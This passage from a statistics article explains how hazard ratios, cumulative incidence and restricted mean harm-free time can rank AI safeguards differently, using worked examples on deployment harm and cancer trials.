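Differences in adjustment can also reverse the ranking of two safeguards. Suppose safeguard A multiplies every deployment's hazard by 0.55 and safeguard B multiplies it by 0.50. If A's developer adjusts for task type and B's does not, the published ratios are 0.55 for A and 0.58 for B, so A appears better. But B is better for both types of deployment, and cumulative incidence at month five is 49.4% with A and 46.7% with B.

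Two teams that both leave out task type may still get different hazard ratios. Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda (2026), in *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates*, note that the unadjusted Cox estimate depends on the censoring pattern. In the two-type population, a team that stopped after two months would get about 0.53 instead of 0.58, because selection would have had less time to bias the estimate.

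Published ratios for AI systems already differ in what they adjust for. Bogdanov and colleagues included model family in their regression, so their odds ratios compare agents from the same family. They ran every test condition with every family, so leaving family out would probably cause little confounding, but it could still move the odds ratios toward one. *Will It Survive?* (2026) studies how long AI-written code stays unmodified and fits two Cox models. One compares code only within the same repository. The other pools repositories and adjusts for contribution size and two repository characteristics. The two models' hazard ratios could differ even if both were free of confounding.

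Comparisons of coding agents may well be confounded by repository, because nobody assigns agents to repositories at random. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared code from the agent Devin with human code. Devin's code was modified significantly sooner in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories, but no analysis within repositories detected a difference. Most of that contrast arose because the 15 analyses treated lines of code as independent. Only 3 of the 22 remained significant once the researchers allowed for the dependence between lines in the same repository.

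### What adjustment is for

The usual reply is that the two ratios are answers to different questions. An operator choosing a safeguard for database migrations needs to know its effect on database migrations. The marginal effect is more relevant to a decision about a whole fleet of deployments.

Some statisticians prefer conditional ratios because a marginal ratio depends on the mix of the population and may not apply elsewhere. Daniel and colleagues quote the argument of Hauck, Anderson and Marcus (1998) that no marginal effect is unique, since every choice of covariates leaves different ones to average over. But Daniel and colleagues point out that each set of covariates also has its own conditional ratio. They note that a model including every cause of the outcome could push the odds ratio for a real effect to zero or infinity.

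A more practical reason to adjust is to gain statistical power. Daniel and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which 188 patients with a chronic liver disease received either a drug or a placebo. The logarithm of the hazard ratio was −0.75 (standard error 0.218) without adjustment and −0.86 (standard error 0.225) after adjustment for bilirubin, a blood marker of liver function. The estimate moved 15% further from zero while its standard error grew by only 3%, so the evidence of an effect became stronger. The two ratios measure different things, but comparing their power is still legitimate because both equal one if the drug does nothing.

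Adjusting for covariates improves power only if they predict the outcome. *Simple Covariate Adjustment for Many Estimands Using Stable Balancing Weights* (2026) found little gain from weakly predictive covariates in simulated survival data, but no substantial loss. An AI developer would therefore want to record whatever best predicts harm, such as task difficulty or tool permissions.

The rule that conditional ratios are further from one can also fail if the effect differs between subgroups, as *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* demonstrates. A safeguard might cut the frail hazard from 0.5 to 0.1 and leave the robust hazard at 0.1. The conditional ratios are then 0.2 and 1, with a geometric mean of 0.45. But the overall hazard falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so the marginal ratio starts at 0.33, further from one than the conditional mean.

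### Turning an adjusted model into a marginal comparison

An analyst doesn't have to give up the marginal comparison in order to adjust. Daniel and colleagues therefore object to using "adjusted" as a synonym for "conditional". The first word describes an analysis, and the second describes the quantity it estimates. The method that joins an adjusted analysis to a marginal quantity is standardisation, which for deployments would work as follows:

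1. Fit a Cox model that includes the safeguard and the covariates.
2. For every deployment in the study, whichever safeguard it had, use the model to predict its probability of being harm-free at time t under the new safeguard, given its own covariates.
3. Average these predictions over all deployments.
4. Do the same for the old safeguard, and compare the two averages.

If X stands for the covariates, γ for their coefficients and n for the number of deployments, the average for safeguard Z is

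S(t | Z) = (1/n) × Σ exp(−H₀(t) × exp(βZ + γXᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the deployments i = 1 to n. In the two-type population, the predictions for month five under the old safeguard are 8.2% for each frail deployment and 60.7% for each robust one, an average of 34.4%. Under the new safeguard they are 28.7% and 77.9%, an average of 53.3%. The difference is 18.8 points, the same as in the unadjusted data. Repeating the calculation at other times gives two complete survival curves, from which the analyst can also obtain restricted mean harm-free times.

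If she needs a marginal hazard ratio, Daniel and colleagues propose simulating many event times from the two curves, with realistic censoring, and fitting an unadjusted Cox model to them. With the first team's data, this would reproduce the second team's 0.58. The second team could not calculate the first team's 0.50 unless it had recorded task type. When studies differ in length, Daniel and colleagues suggest simulating all of them over the shortest follow-up. The result is still an average over time, because hazards that are proportional within task types generally aren't proportional overall.

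In the liver trial, this procedure gave a marginal hazard ratio of 0.45. The standard error of its logarithm was 0.196, about 10% smaller than without adjustment. So adjustment does improve precision when both analyses estimate the same quantity. *Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (2025) proposes a model with the marginal ratio as a parameter, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

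Standardisation also partly answers the objection that marginal effects do not carry over to other populations, because the analyst can weight the predictions to match any mix of the measured covariates. If only a tenth of an operator's own deployments are frail, the expected difference at month five is 0.1 × 20.4 + 0.9 × 17.2 ≈ 17.5 points instead of 18.8. This assumes that the model is correct and that the safeguard has the same effect within each task type in the new setting. The covariates must also describe the deployment before the safeguard could affect it. Task type and initial permissions qualify, but the number of tool calls during a run does not, since a safeguard may work by reducing it.

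## One ratio cannot describe risks that change order

Even after standardisation, a marginal hazard ratio is an average over time. Averaging loses little information when the ratio changes only from 0.50 to 0.58. But when one system is safer at first and the other is safer later, the average can hide that reversal, which is the most important result.

Suppose AI system A has a constant hazard of 0.05 a month, while system B has a hazard of 0.02 a month for the first six months and 0.10 a month after that. B might depend on a filter that users learn to bypass after about half a year. All deployments of a system have the same hazard, so frailty does not affect the comparison.

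A's cumulative hazard at month t is 0.05t. B's is 0.02t up to month 6 and 0.12 + 0.10(t − 6) afterwards. B's hazard rises above A's at month 6, but B has caused much less harm by then, so its cumulative incidence stays below A's until 0.05t = 0.12 + 0.10(t − 6), at t = 9.6 months.

| Months of follow-up | Cumulative incidence, A | Cumulative incidence, B | Hazard ratio of B to A, Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
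| 6 | 25.9% | 11.3% | 0.40 |
| 9 | 36.2% | 34.3% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 39.3% | 40.5% | 0.95 |
| 12 | 45.1% | 51.3% | 1.07 |
| 24 | 69.9% | 85.3% | 1.36 |

The last column gives the Cox estimate in a very large test with equal groups and no dropout. Only the length of the test differs between rows. In a ten-month test the estimate still favours B, although by then B has caused harm in more deployments than A. The estimate does not reach one until the test lasts nearly 11 months.

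A team that stopped observing at month 6 would have no reason to doubt its statistical model, because the hazards are exactly proportional until then. If the ratio of 0.40 held for a full year, 21.3% of B's deployments would have caused harm by month 12, but the true figure is 51.3%.

### What the Cox model averages

For each harm, the Cox model gives the probability that it occurred in a B deployment. The estimated hazard ratio is the one that makes these probabilities add up to the number of harms in B deployments. In the earlier example with twelve deployments, two of the five harms occurred under the new safeguard, and the five probabilities add up to two when the ratio is 0.47.

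Suppose an operator runs 1,000 deployments of each system for a year. B causes 113 harms in the first six months, about 88 fewer than a constant ratio of 1.07 would predict from the risk sets. In the next six months it causes 400, about 88 more than predicted. The two errors cancel, so the estimate is 1.07, although the true ratio is 0.4 in the first six months and 2.0 in the next six.

In a large sample, the estimate satisfies

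HR = ∫ v(t) h_B(t) dt / ∫ v(t) h_A(t) dt, with v(t) = π_A(t) π_B(t) / (π_A(t) + HR × π_B(t)),

for groups of equal size. Here π_A(t) and π_B(t) are the shares of each group still in the risk set at time t. HR appears on both sides, so a computer has to find it by trial. Because A's hazard is constant, the result is a weighted average of 0.4 and 2.0. With twelve months of follow-up, the first half-year has 58% of the weight, and 0.58 × 0.4 + 0.42 × 2.0 = 1.07. With nine months, the period before the crossing has 71% of the weight, which gives 0.86.

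Statisticians usually describe the estimate as a weighted average of the logarithm of the changing ratio. Meng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Debiased Learning of Average Hazard Under Non-Proportional Hazards*, give an approximation of this kind:

log HR ≈ ∫ w(t) h_A(t) log(h_B(t)/h_A(t)) dt / ∫ w(t) h_A(t) dt.

For equal groups, w(t) is proportional to π_A π_B / (π_A + π_B). The approximation is good only if the ratio stays fairly close to one. For A and B over twelve months, it gives 0.79, which is below one when it should be above one. But both formulas show that the weights depend on which subjects are still under observation, so Meng and colleagues warn that two studies of identical effects can produce different hazard ratios if they enroll or lose subjects at different rates.

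Suppose harm-free deployments of both systems drop out at a rate of 0.10 a month, for reasons unrelated to harm. Fewer deployments then remain in the months when B is worse, and the estimated twelve-month hazard ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.86. If instead none drop out, but the operator starts new deployments steadily through the year and analyses them all at the end, most have run for only part of the year and the estimate is 0.73. The random dropout would not bias Kaplan–Meier estimates of cumulative incidence, which would still average 45.1% and 51.3% at month 12.

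Stensrud and Hernán (2020), in *Why Test for Proportional Hazards?*, measured the effect of dropout in three simulated trials of 50,000 people each. They analysed each trial in full, then again after randomly censoring enough people to lose about a fifth of the events. In one trial, the hazard ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, while the difference in three-year survival stayed at 3.6 percentage points. The other two ratios changed less, from 0.69 to 0.71 and from 1.27 to 1.34. Dickman (2024), in *On the proportional hazards assumption in Cox regression*, reproduces these results and accepts the point, but objects that all three trials depart so far from proportionality that he would not report a single ratio for any of them. He asks how large the problem is when proportional hazards is a reasonable assumption.

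Some other averages don't depend on random dropout. *Simultaneous inference procedures for the comparison of multiple characteristics* describes an average hazard ratio that weights each moment by the product of the two survival curves. If deployments of A and B are paired at random, A's causes harm first within twelve months in 37.5% of pairs, B's does in 35.8%, and neither causes harm in the rest. The average ratio is B's share divided by A's, or 0.358/0.375 ≈ 0.95. It slightly favours B because many of A's harms come early.

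Meng and colleagues instead recommend the average hazard, which is cumulative incidence divided by mean harm-free time up to the horizon. Over twelve months, it is 0.050 harms per harm-free month for A and 0.053 for B, a ratio of 1.06 in A's favour. So two reasonable averages of the same curves rank the systems in opposite order. Both averages also depend on the horizon, and at nine months both favour B. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that when hazards are not proportional, a single number is often inadequate, and analysts may need to show the survival curves alongside several measures.

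### A lung cancer trial with crossing curves

Crossing curves also occur in real trials. *Weighted hazard ratio estimation for delayed and diminishing treatment effect* (2022) cites the lung cancer trial IPASS as an example of non-proportional hazards. Mok, Wu and colleagues (2009) report its results in *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma*. The trial enrolled patients in East Asia who had advanced lung adenocarcinoma, had received no previous chemotherapy, and were nonsmokers or former light smokers. It randomly assigned 609 patients to gefitinib, a daily tablet that blocks a growth signal in some tumours, and 608 to chemotherapy. Patients took gefitinib until their disease progressed or they had another reason to stop, while chemotherapy lasted at most six three-week cycles.

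The main outcome was time to progression or death. The proportion of patients free of progression was higher with chemotherapy for the first six months and higher with gefitinib for the next sixteen. The medians were almost identical, at 5.7 months with gefitinib and 5.8 with chemotherapy, because the two curves crossed at about that time. After twelve months, 24.9% of the gefitinib group and 6.7% of the chemotherapy group were free of progression. The Cox model gave a hazard ratio of 0.74 for gefitinib (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.85), and Mok and colleagues concluded that gefitinib was superior.

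If the hazards were proportional, the proportion of gefitinib patients free of progression at any time would equal the chemotherapy proportion raised to the power of the hazard ratio, 0.74. At 5.8 months, when half the chemotherapy group was free of progression, the formula predicts about 60% for gefitinib, but the actual figure was about half. At twelve months it predicts 13.5%, but the actual figure was 24.9%. The single ratio therefore implies an early benefit that did not occur and understates the late one. A trial with only a few months of follow-up would have favoured chemotherapy.

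The crossing may have occurred because gefitinib's effect depended on whether the tumour had a mutation in the gene EGFR. Among the 437 patients whose mutation status could be determined from tumour samples, the hazard ratio was 0.48 for the 261 with a mutation and 2.85 for the 176 without one, so the overall ratio of 0.74 describes neither group. Gefitinib shrank tumours in 71.2% of patients with a mutation but in only one patient without. Patients without a mutation probably progressed early on gefitinib, so those who remained were increasingly people the drug helped. The end of chemotherapy within the first six months may also have contributed to the crossing.

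An AI safeguard could produce the same pattern if it reduced harm in one kind of deployment and increased it in another. When two harm curves cross, it is therefore worth checking whether the deployments that benefit differ from the others in task type, permissions or another recorded characteristic.

Opposite effects can also cancel almost completely. Dickman shows results from a Dutch trial that compared limited with extended removal of lymph nodes in stomach cancer. More patients died soon after the extended operation, but those who survived did better later, and the survival curves crossed after 53 months. The Cox model gave a hazard ratio of 0.97 (p = 0.73), which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the choice of operation made no difference. Gregory and colleagues warn that the log-rank test, the standard test for comparing two survival curves, can also miss a difference when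 hazards cross.

### Whether to test for proportional hazards

Analysts often test the proportional hazards assumption before they report a single ratio. Stensrud and Hernán call such tests unnecessary because they expect the assumption to be false in almost every medical study. A treatment may take time to work, or it may have opposite effects early and late. Even a constant effect usually produces a changing ratio when patients differ in frailty. They therefore think a test that finds no departure from proportionality probably had too little data. They recommend treating the Cox estimate as a weighted average and also reporting differences in survival, or in restricted mean survival time, at times chosen in advance.

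Sjölander and Dickman (2024), in *Why test for proportional hazards—or any other model assumptions?*, agree that no hazards are exactly proportional, but point out that no variable is exactly normally distributed either. In a large enough sample, a test will reject any model. They think the useful question is whether hazards are close enough to proportional for the model to be reasonably accurate, and they worry that readers will take "tests are unnecessary" to mean that nobody has to check.

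They also dispute the claim that frailty makes even approximate proportionality implausible. If a treatment raises risk by 80% at the start of follow-up and by 90% at the end, the growing effect can offset the loss of frail patients, so the observed ratio stays at 1.8. They add that logistic regression requires a similar coincidence, because unmeasured causes of disease would have to average out to exactly the curve the model assumes. They argue that anyone who rejects the Cox model for this reason should also reject many other regression models.

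How plausible the cancellation is depends on how common the harm is. The gamma frailty model from earlier makes this precise. For the observed ratio to remain constant at HR, the ratio r(t) by which the new safeguard multiplies each deployment's hazard would have to be

r(t) = HR × S₀(t)^(θ(1 − HR)),

where S₀(t) is harm-free survival under the old safeguard and θ is the frailty variance. With an HR of 0.5 and θ = 1, r would start at 0.50 and fall to 0.47 by the time 10% of the old group had caused harm. That is a small improvement, and a safeguard might well achieve something close to it by chance. But r would have to reach 0.35 when half the old group had caused harm and 0.16 when 90% had. A safeguard that happened to become three times as effective on exactly this schedule would be remarkable. For rare harms, then, frailty gives little reason to reject approximate proportionality, but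 for common ones it gives a strong reason.

Dumas and Stensrud call such cancellations "miraculous" in discussing when hazard ratios agree with comparisons of risk. In a 2025 commentary, Stensrud and Hernán argued that proportional hazards are implausible and unnecessary in most medical studies, particularly randomised trials. Dickman found a similar argument reasonable when they made it in earlier correspondence with him, but he considers it different from the one they published in 2020. Testing for proportional hazards matters less if an analyst can estimate cumulative incidence without assuming them.

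Reviews of published trials have found non-proportional hazards in a sizeable minority. *Are non-constant rates and non-proportional treatment effects accounted for* cites a review that reconstructed patient data from published curves and found evidence of non-proportionality in 13 of 54 trials. In the paper's own survey, only 7 of 64 trials reported checking for it. *Assessment of proportional hazard assumption in aggregate data* found violations in 12 of 62 treatment comparisons, and these were more common when the two treatments worked by different mechanisms. By analogy, an operator should be especially wary of a single ratio when comparing safeguards that work by different mechanisms, such as an output filter and a limit on an agent's permissions.

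These counts cannot settle the dispute, because trials without a detected departure may have had too few events. According to *Variables with time-varying effects and the Cox model*, researchers usually design trials with just enough power to detect the treatment effect, which is too little to show how the hazard ratio changes over time. Tests of AI systems may have the same weakness. If 20 deployments of A and 20 of B were followed for a year, about 19 would cause harm, and a comparison of the two half-years would miss the fivefold change in the ratio more often than not. But with tens of thousands of harms, a change in the ratio from 0.50 to 0.52 could be statistically significant even though it would hardly matter to anyone choosing a safeguard.

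Dickman notes that no test detects every kind of departure from proportional hazards, and that the most common test looks for a ratio that changes steadily with time or the logarithm of time. That test could easily miss a ratio that rises and then falls back, as in the earlier frailty example, where it went from 0.50 to 0.73 and then to 0.54. No test can detect a change that occurs after observation ends, so a six-month comparison of A and B would pass any test of proportionality, apart from false alarms, however many deployments it included.

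### Separate ratios for separate periods

Analysts often respond to non-proportional hazards by dividing follow-up into periods and estimating a ratio for each, which Gregory and colleagues list among the alternatives to a single ratio. This works well for A and B if the analyst divides the year at month 6, because the ratios are then 0.40 and 2.0, but she would have to know to divide it there. With three four-month periods, the ratios are 0.40, about 1.16 and 2.0, which makes a sudden deterioration look gradual. Shorter periods would locate the change more precisely, but each would contain fewer harms, so its estimate would be less certain.

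A more serious problem is that only the first period starts with comparable groups. In *The hazards of period specific and weighted hazard ratios*, Bartlett, Morris and colleagues (2020) therefore object to interpreting a change in these ratios as a change in the treatment's effect. They imagine a trial of a new drug given after cancer surgery. Surgery has cured half the patients, though nobody knows which, and the drug halves the hazard of relapse among the rest at all times.

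Suppose that uncured patients relapse at a rate of 1 per year on standard care and 0.5 per year on the new drug. The table shows relapses per year at risk, which a trial could observe without knowing who was cured.

| Year | Relapse rate, standard care | Relapse rate, new drug | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.162 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.112 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 2.45 |

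Stopping the drug after two years would be a mistake, because it still halves the hazard of every uncured patient who takes it. By year 3, the standard group has few uncured patients left to relapse. After four years, 43.2% of the drug group have relapsed, compared with 49.1% of the standard group.

System B and the new drug both have a late ratio of 2 or more, but for different reasons. In the surgery example both rates fall, whereas B's hazard rises from 0.02 to 0.10. If each deployment's own hazard were constant, losing frail deployments could only lower the group's hazard, so B's rise must mean that something about its deployments or their circumstances changed over time. The period-specific ratios alone do not show this, because a ratio can rise when its numerator rises or when its denominator falls.

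Weighting the periods differently does not remove the problem. A trial analyst who expects a delayed effect may give later events more weight, but selection affects those events most. Bartlett and colleagues note in their 2020 comment that a weighted hazard ratio can exceed one even if survival is better with the new treatment throughout. They were responding to a simulation study that had suggested both period-specific and weighted ratios. The study's simulated patients differed only in treatment, so frailty could not affect the results.

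Period-specific ratios still have the population-level meaning that Bartlett and colleagues (2026) defend. For A and B, the ratio of 2.0 correctly compares how fast the remaining deployments will cause harm after month 6. An operator could use it to plan monitoring for the second half of the year. To decide which system to launch, she also needs to know how much harm each will have caused by then.

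## Comparing cumulative incidence and mean harm-free time instead

Critics of the hazard ratio usually recommend comparing survival curves at one chosen time or by the area under them. For safeguards, these comparisons give the difference in cumulative incidence at a horizon τ or the difference in restricted mean harm-free time up to τ. Uno, Claggett and colleagues (2014) argued for this approach to cancer researchers in *Moving Beyond the Hazard Ratio in Quantifying the Between-Group Difference*. When little is known in advance about how two groups will differ, they advise choosing a measure before the study starts that is clinically meaningful and does not depend on a statistical model.

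Bartlett and colleagues consider differences or ratios of risk easier to interpret correctly than a hazard ratio. However, according to Meng, Tian and Uno (2026), in *A Cosine-Projection Framework for Choosing Among Cox HR, D-RMST, and Average-Hazard Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2025 draft guidance still recommends the log-rank test for a formal primary analysis of overall survival, with a Cox hazard ratio as the summary.

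### Estimates and standard errors

Suppose d_j of the n_j deployments at risk cause harm in week j. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of cumulative incidence is

F(t) = 1 − Π (1 − d_j/n_j),

where the product runs over all weeks up to t in which a harm occurred. Its variance comes from Greenwood's formula:

Var F(t) ≈ S(t)² × Σ d_j / (n_j(n_j − d_j)).

In the earlier twelve-deployment example, the standard error for the old safeguard is 0.417 × √[1/(6 × 5) + 1/(4 × 3) + 1/(3 × 2)] = 0.417 × √0.283 ≈ 0.22. The standard error for the new safeguard is also about 0.22. Because the two groups are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances. Cumulative incidence at ten weeks is 18 percentage points lower with the new safeguard, with a 95% interval from 43 points higher to 79 points lower.

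Mean harm-free time is the area under the same curve. A harm in week j lowers the curve from then on, so its influence on the total depends on A_j, the area between week j and the horizon:

Var(area) ≈ Σ A_j² × d_j / (n_j(n_j − d_j)).

For the old safeguard the remaining areas after the three harms are 5.2, 2.7 and 0.8 weeks, and the standard error is 1.3 weeks. For the new one it is 0.7. The new safeguard gains 1.8 harm-free weeks out of ten, with an interval from −1.1 to 4.6. (Both intervals rely on an approximation that works poorly with only five harms.)

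If every deployment runs until it causes harm or reaches the horizon, these formulas are unnecessary. The analyst can record X = min(T, τ) for each deployment and compare two ordinary averages. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, derive the variance of X from the survival curve:

Var X = 2∫₀^τ t S(t) dt − (∫₀^τ S(t) dt)².

Censoring before the horizon makes the true standard error larger than this formula gives. For such data they prefer to fit a smooth, flexible model to each group separately, without assuming proportional hazards, because they think the area under a Kaplan–Meier curve may be unreliable.

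### When retirement or patching comes first

An operator may retire a deployment before it has caused any harm, or install a patch that replaces the version under test. The Kaplan–Meier method can only treat this as censoring. It then estimates, under the usual assumption about censoring, how many deployments would have caused harm if nobody had retired or patched any. To find out how many actually will cause harm, the analyst needs the Aalen–Johansen method, which treats retirement as a competing event:

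F(t) = Σ S*(t_j−) × d_j/n_j.

Here S*(t_j−) is the share of deployments still harm-free and in service just before week j. If the deployment that left the old group at week 3 was retired, the three harms add 1 × 1/6, 4/6 × 1/4 and 3/6 × 1/3, totaling 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 58% because it treats the retired deployment as if it would have continued to face the same risk as the others.

This choice can reverse a comparison. In the crossing example, system B's hazard starts below A's and rises above it after six months. If operators retire no deployments, A causes harm in 45.1% of its deployments by month 12 and B in 51.3%. If operators retire harm-free deployments of both systems at a rate of 0.10 a month, the Aalen–Johansen figures are 27.8% for A and 25.6% for B. B's figure is now lower than A's because operators retire many of B's deployments before its hazard rises.

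Both pairs of figures are correct. A developer who wants to know how the systems would behave if left running should use the first pair, and an operator whose retirement policy is fixed should use the second. The operator should also report retirements alongside harms. A safeguard that shut down half of all deployments on the first day would have a low Aalen–Johansen curve for harm, because those deployments could no longer cause any.

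The analyst must also decide whether mean harm-free time should include the months after retirement. The area under 1 − F(t) counts those months as harm-free. If only months in service matter, the analyst should use the area under S* instead.

### The two-type population at month five

In the two-type population, where the new safeguard halves every hazard, the results at month five with 500 deployments per group and no censoring are:

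| | Old safeguard | New safeguard | Improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence | 65.6% | 46.7% | 18.8 points (12.8 to 24.9) |
| Mean harm-free time | 2.89 months | 3.64 months | 0.75 months (0.53 to 0.98) |

The standard error of the first difference is √(0.656 × 0.344/500 + 0.467 × 0.533/500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points. For the second difference, the formula for Var X gives standard deviations of 1.88 and 1.74 months, so the standard error is √((1.88² + 1.74²)/500) ≈ 0.115 months. In a group of 500, the new safeguard prevents about 94 deployments from causing harm by month five and adds about 377 harm-free months.

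Both measures include all 500 deployments in each group, even those that failed on the first day, so they avoid built-in selection bias. Dumas and Stensrud make the same point about comparisons of survival.

Neither measure can therefore make a better safeguard look worse, as the hazard ratio did in the earlier reversal example. If each deployment is at least as likely to be harm-free at every time under the new safeguard, the average probability across deployments is also at least as high. Cumulative incidence is then no higher, and mean harm-free time no shorter, at any horizon.

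Both differences are also collapsible. The difference in cumulative incidence is the average of the differences within the two types, as shown earlier. The area under an average of two curves is the average of their areas, so the same is true of the difference in mean harm-free time. The new safeguard adds 1.02 months for frail deployments and 0.49 months for robust ones, an average of 0.75.

Stating an effect in months also changes how large it appears. *Assessment of proportional hazard assumption in aggregate data* found that hazard ratios in published trials consistently suggested larger effects than ratios of mean survival time did. In one trial, the hazard ratio was 0.48 and the ratio of means was 0.67. In the two-type population, the old safeguard's mean is 79% of the new one's, while the Cox hazard ratio is 0.58. Mean harm-free time cannot exceed the 5-month horizon, so even a perfect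 safeguard could raise it only from 2.89 months to 5.

For rare harms, the difference in mean harm-free time can become too small to be useful. If a safeguard lowers the one-year risk from 0.1% to 0.05% and the hazards are constant, it adds an average of about 0.003 months, or two hours, of harm-free time per deployment over that year. People can act on the same result more easily when it is reported as five fewer harms per 10,000 deployments.

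### When the two measures disagree

In the crossing example, which system looks better over one year depends on the measure. Cumulative incidence of harm at month 12 is 6.2 percentage points lower for A, but mean harm-free time is longer for B, at 9.66 months compared with 9.02 for A.

| Horizon | Cumulative incidence, A | Cumulative incidence, B | Lower incidence | Longer mean harm-free time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
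| 6 months | 25.9% | 11.3% | B, by 14.6 points | B, by 0.47 months |
| 12 months | 45.1% | 51.3% | A, by 6.2 points | B, by 0.63 months |
| 18 months | 59.3% | 73.3% | A, by 13.9 points | A, by 0.02 months |
| 24 months | 69.9% | 85.3% | A, by 15.5 points | A, by 0.92 months |

Cumulative incidence does not depend on when harms occur before the horizon, but mean harm-free time does. Over a year, a harm in the first week reduces harm-free time by nearly twelve months, and one in the last week reduces it by almost nothing. B causes more harms than A, but most of them come late. B gains 0.71 months of harm-free time per deployment over A before the curves cross at 9.6 months, then loses only 0.08 by month 12. Its lead lasts until nearly month 18.

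A larger sample would not resolve the disagreement between the measures. With 1,000 deployments of each system, the difference in incidence would clearly favour A (95% interval about 1.8 to 10.6 points), while the difference in means would clearly favour B (about 0.32 to 0.95 months). The Cox hazard ratio of 1.07 would show no clear difference, with an interval of roughly 0.94 to 1.21.

Which measure an operator needs depends on the kind of loss a harm causes. If an agent leaks customers' medical records, the damage is much the same in month 2 as in month 11, so the operator should compare cumulative incidence at the planned replacement date. If the main loss is that a deployment stops doing useful work after its first harm, the operator should compare mean harm-free time. Delaying harm can also be valuable when a reliable fix is coming. If the fix arrives in month 9 as planned, B is better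 on both measures up to that date.

If both kinds of loss matter, the operator can weigh one against the other. Over a year, 1,000 deployments of B cause about 62 more harms than 1,000 of A and provide about 632 more harm-free months. B is therefore the better choice if the operator would give up less than about ten harm-free months to prevent one harm, and A if the operator would give up more.

Royston and Parmar prefer the mean to a comparison at a single time, which they call a snapshot, because the mean reflects the entire history up to the horizon and a snapshot shows little about what happened before or after. This helps when timing matters, but it also means a long early lead can outweigh a worse final total. For crossing curves, Dehbi, Royston and Hackshaw (2017), in *Life expectancy difference and life expectancy ratio*, suggest calculating the difference in means over at least two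 intervals. In the first year B has 0.63 more harm-free months per deployment than A, and in the second year it has 1.55 fewer. Both figures are areas between the curves for all deployments, so neither compares only the survivors.

### Choosing the horizon

Both measures require a horizon, and as the table shows, the choice can determine which system looks safer. Royston and Parmar compared the hazard ratio, median survival, restricted mean survival and survival at a fixed time on nine criteria. The restricted mean failed only the criterion that a measure should not need a chosen time point. They argue that needing one may even be an advantage, because researchers must then state what period their result covers.

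They also show how to choose a horizon for statistical power. Using survival figures from a trial in advanced ovarian cancer, they designed one hypothetical trial with a constant hazard ratio of 0.71 and another in which the ratio rose from 0.53 to 1 over eight years. Both trials recruited patients for five years and followed them for three more. The first trial needed the fewest patients with a horizon of 7.5 years, and the second with a horizon of 4.3 years. Moving either horizon up to a year earlier or later added at most nine patients to the totals of 461 and 326, so the researchers could have picked a clinically convenient horizon near the optimum.

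An analyst who chooses the horizon after seeing the results can pick the one that makes a preferred system look best. Royston and Parmar acknowledge this temptation and allow the final horizon to depend on the precision of the data, but not on the observed treatment effect. *Beyond Fixed Restriction Time (2025)* instead selects the horizon from the data to maximise power. This may help detect an effect, but an operator deciding on a one-year contract gains little from an estimate over whichever horizon showed the clearest difference.

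For a safeguard, the horizon can often be based on the decision at hand, such as the planned replacement date or the step limit of an agent run. But neither measure includes harm beyond the horizon, so at six months neither shows that B is about to get worse. Choosing a longer horizon does not help if few deployments have run that long. In *Efficiency of nonparametric superiority tests based on restricted mean survival time*, Magirr, Wang and colleagues (2024) had to shorten the horizon in some simulated trials because nobody in one group was left under observation. The alternative is to assume a shape for the rest of the curve.

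### When no harm occurs

If none of 500 deployments causes harm by the horizon, the Kaplan–Meier curve stays at one. Estimated cumulative incidence is zero, and Greenwood's formula gives a standard error of zero too, which would wrongly imply certainty. An exact calculation gives an upper bound instead. If the true risk were p, the probability of seeing no harm would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

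p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

or 0.6% for 500 deployments. This is a one-sided 95% bound, and it assumes that every deployment reached the horizon and that they failed independently of each other. To show in this way that the risk is below one in a million, an operator would need about three million deployments without harm.

The bound also limits how much harm-free time a safeguard could lose. A failure before month five removes at most five months of harm-free time, so if the risk is below 0.6%, the average loss is below 0.03 months, or about a day.

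If neither group has any harms, the estimated difference is zero, but the risk in either group could still be as high as about 0.6%. Such a test can show that both safeguards are fairly good, but not which is better. The hazard ratio cannot show even that both are fairly good, because the Cox calculation uses only the times when harm occurs, and there are none.

### Power compared with the log-rank test

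Replacing the hazard ratio could make it harder to detect a difference between safeguards. Freidlin and Korn (2019), in *Methods for Accommodating Nonproportional Hazards in Clinical Trials*, ask whether the new methods are ready for a trial's primary analysis. They point out that trials are designed around a formal test for an effect, and that estimating its size is a separate matter. An operator could therefore test for a difference with one method and report its size with another, but the two might disagree, as they do for A and B.

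The published evidence on power appears contradictory. In simulations based on the ovarian cancer trial, Royston and Parmar found that the log-rank test and the test of mean survival had nearly equal power when hazards were proportional (90.7% and 89.6% with one year of recruitment). When the treatment effect faded, the log-rank test had 81.2% power and the test of mean survival had 89.4%. Magirr and colleagues cite several other studies that found little loss of power from testing mean survival under proportional hazards, but also one by Freidlin and colleagues that found a substantial advantage for the hazard-based analysis.

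Magirr and colleagues explain the conflict with simulated trials that vary both the event rate and the pattern of censoring. Every trial had a hazard ratio of 0.67, but three-year survival in the treated group was 90%, 60% or 20%, and recruitment ranged from instant to slow. The two tests had similar power when events were common or when censoring was spread over much of the study. The log-rank test was considerably more powerful when events were rare and nearly everyone stayed under observation until the end. Many evaluations of AI agents resemble the second case, since harm is rare and every run continues to the same step limit.

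The formulas in *A Cosine-Projection Framework* show why. For small effects, Meng and colleagues write each test as a weighted sum of the differences in hazard over time. With equal groups and the same censoring in both, the weights are

log-rank: S₀(t) × S_C(t)

mean harm-free time: (R₀(τ) − R₀(t)) / R₀(τ),

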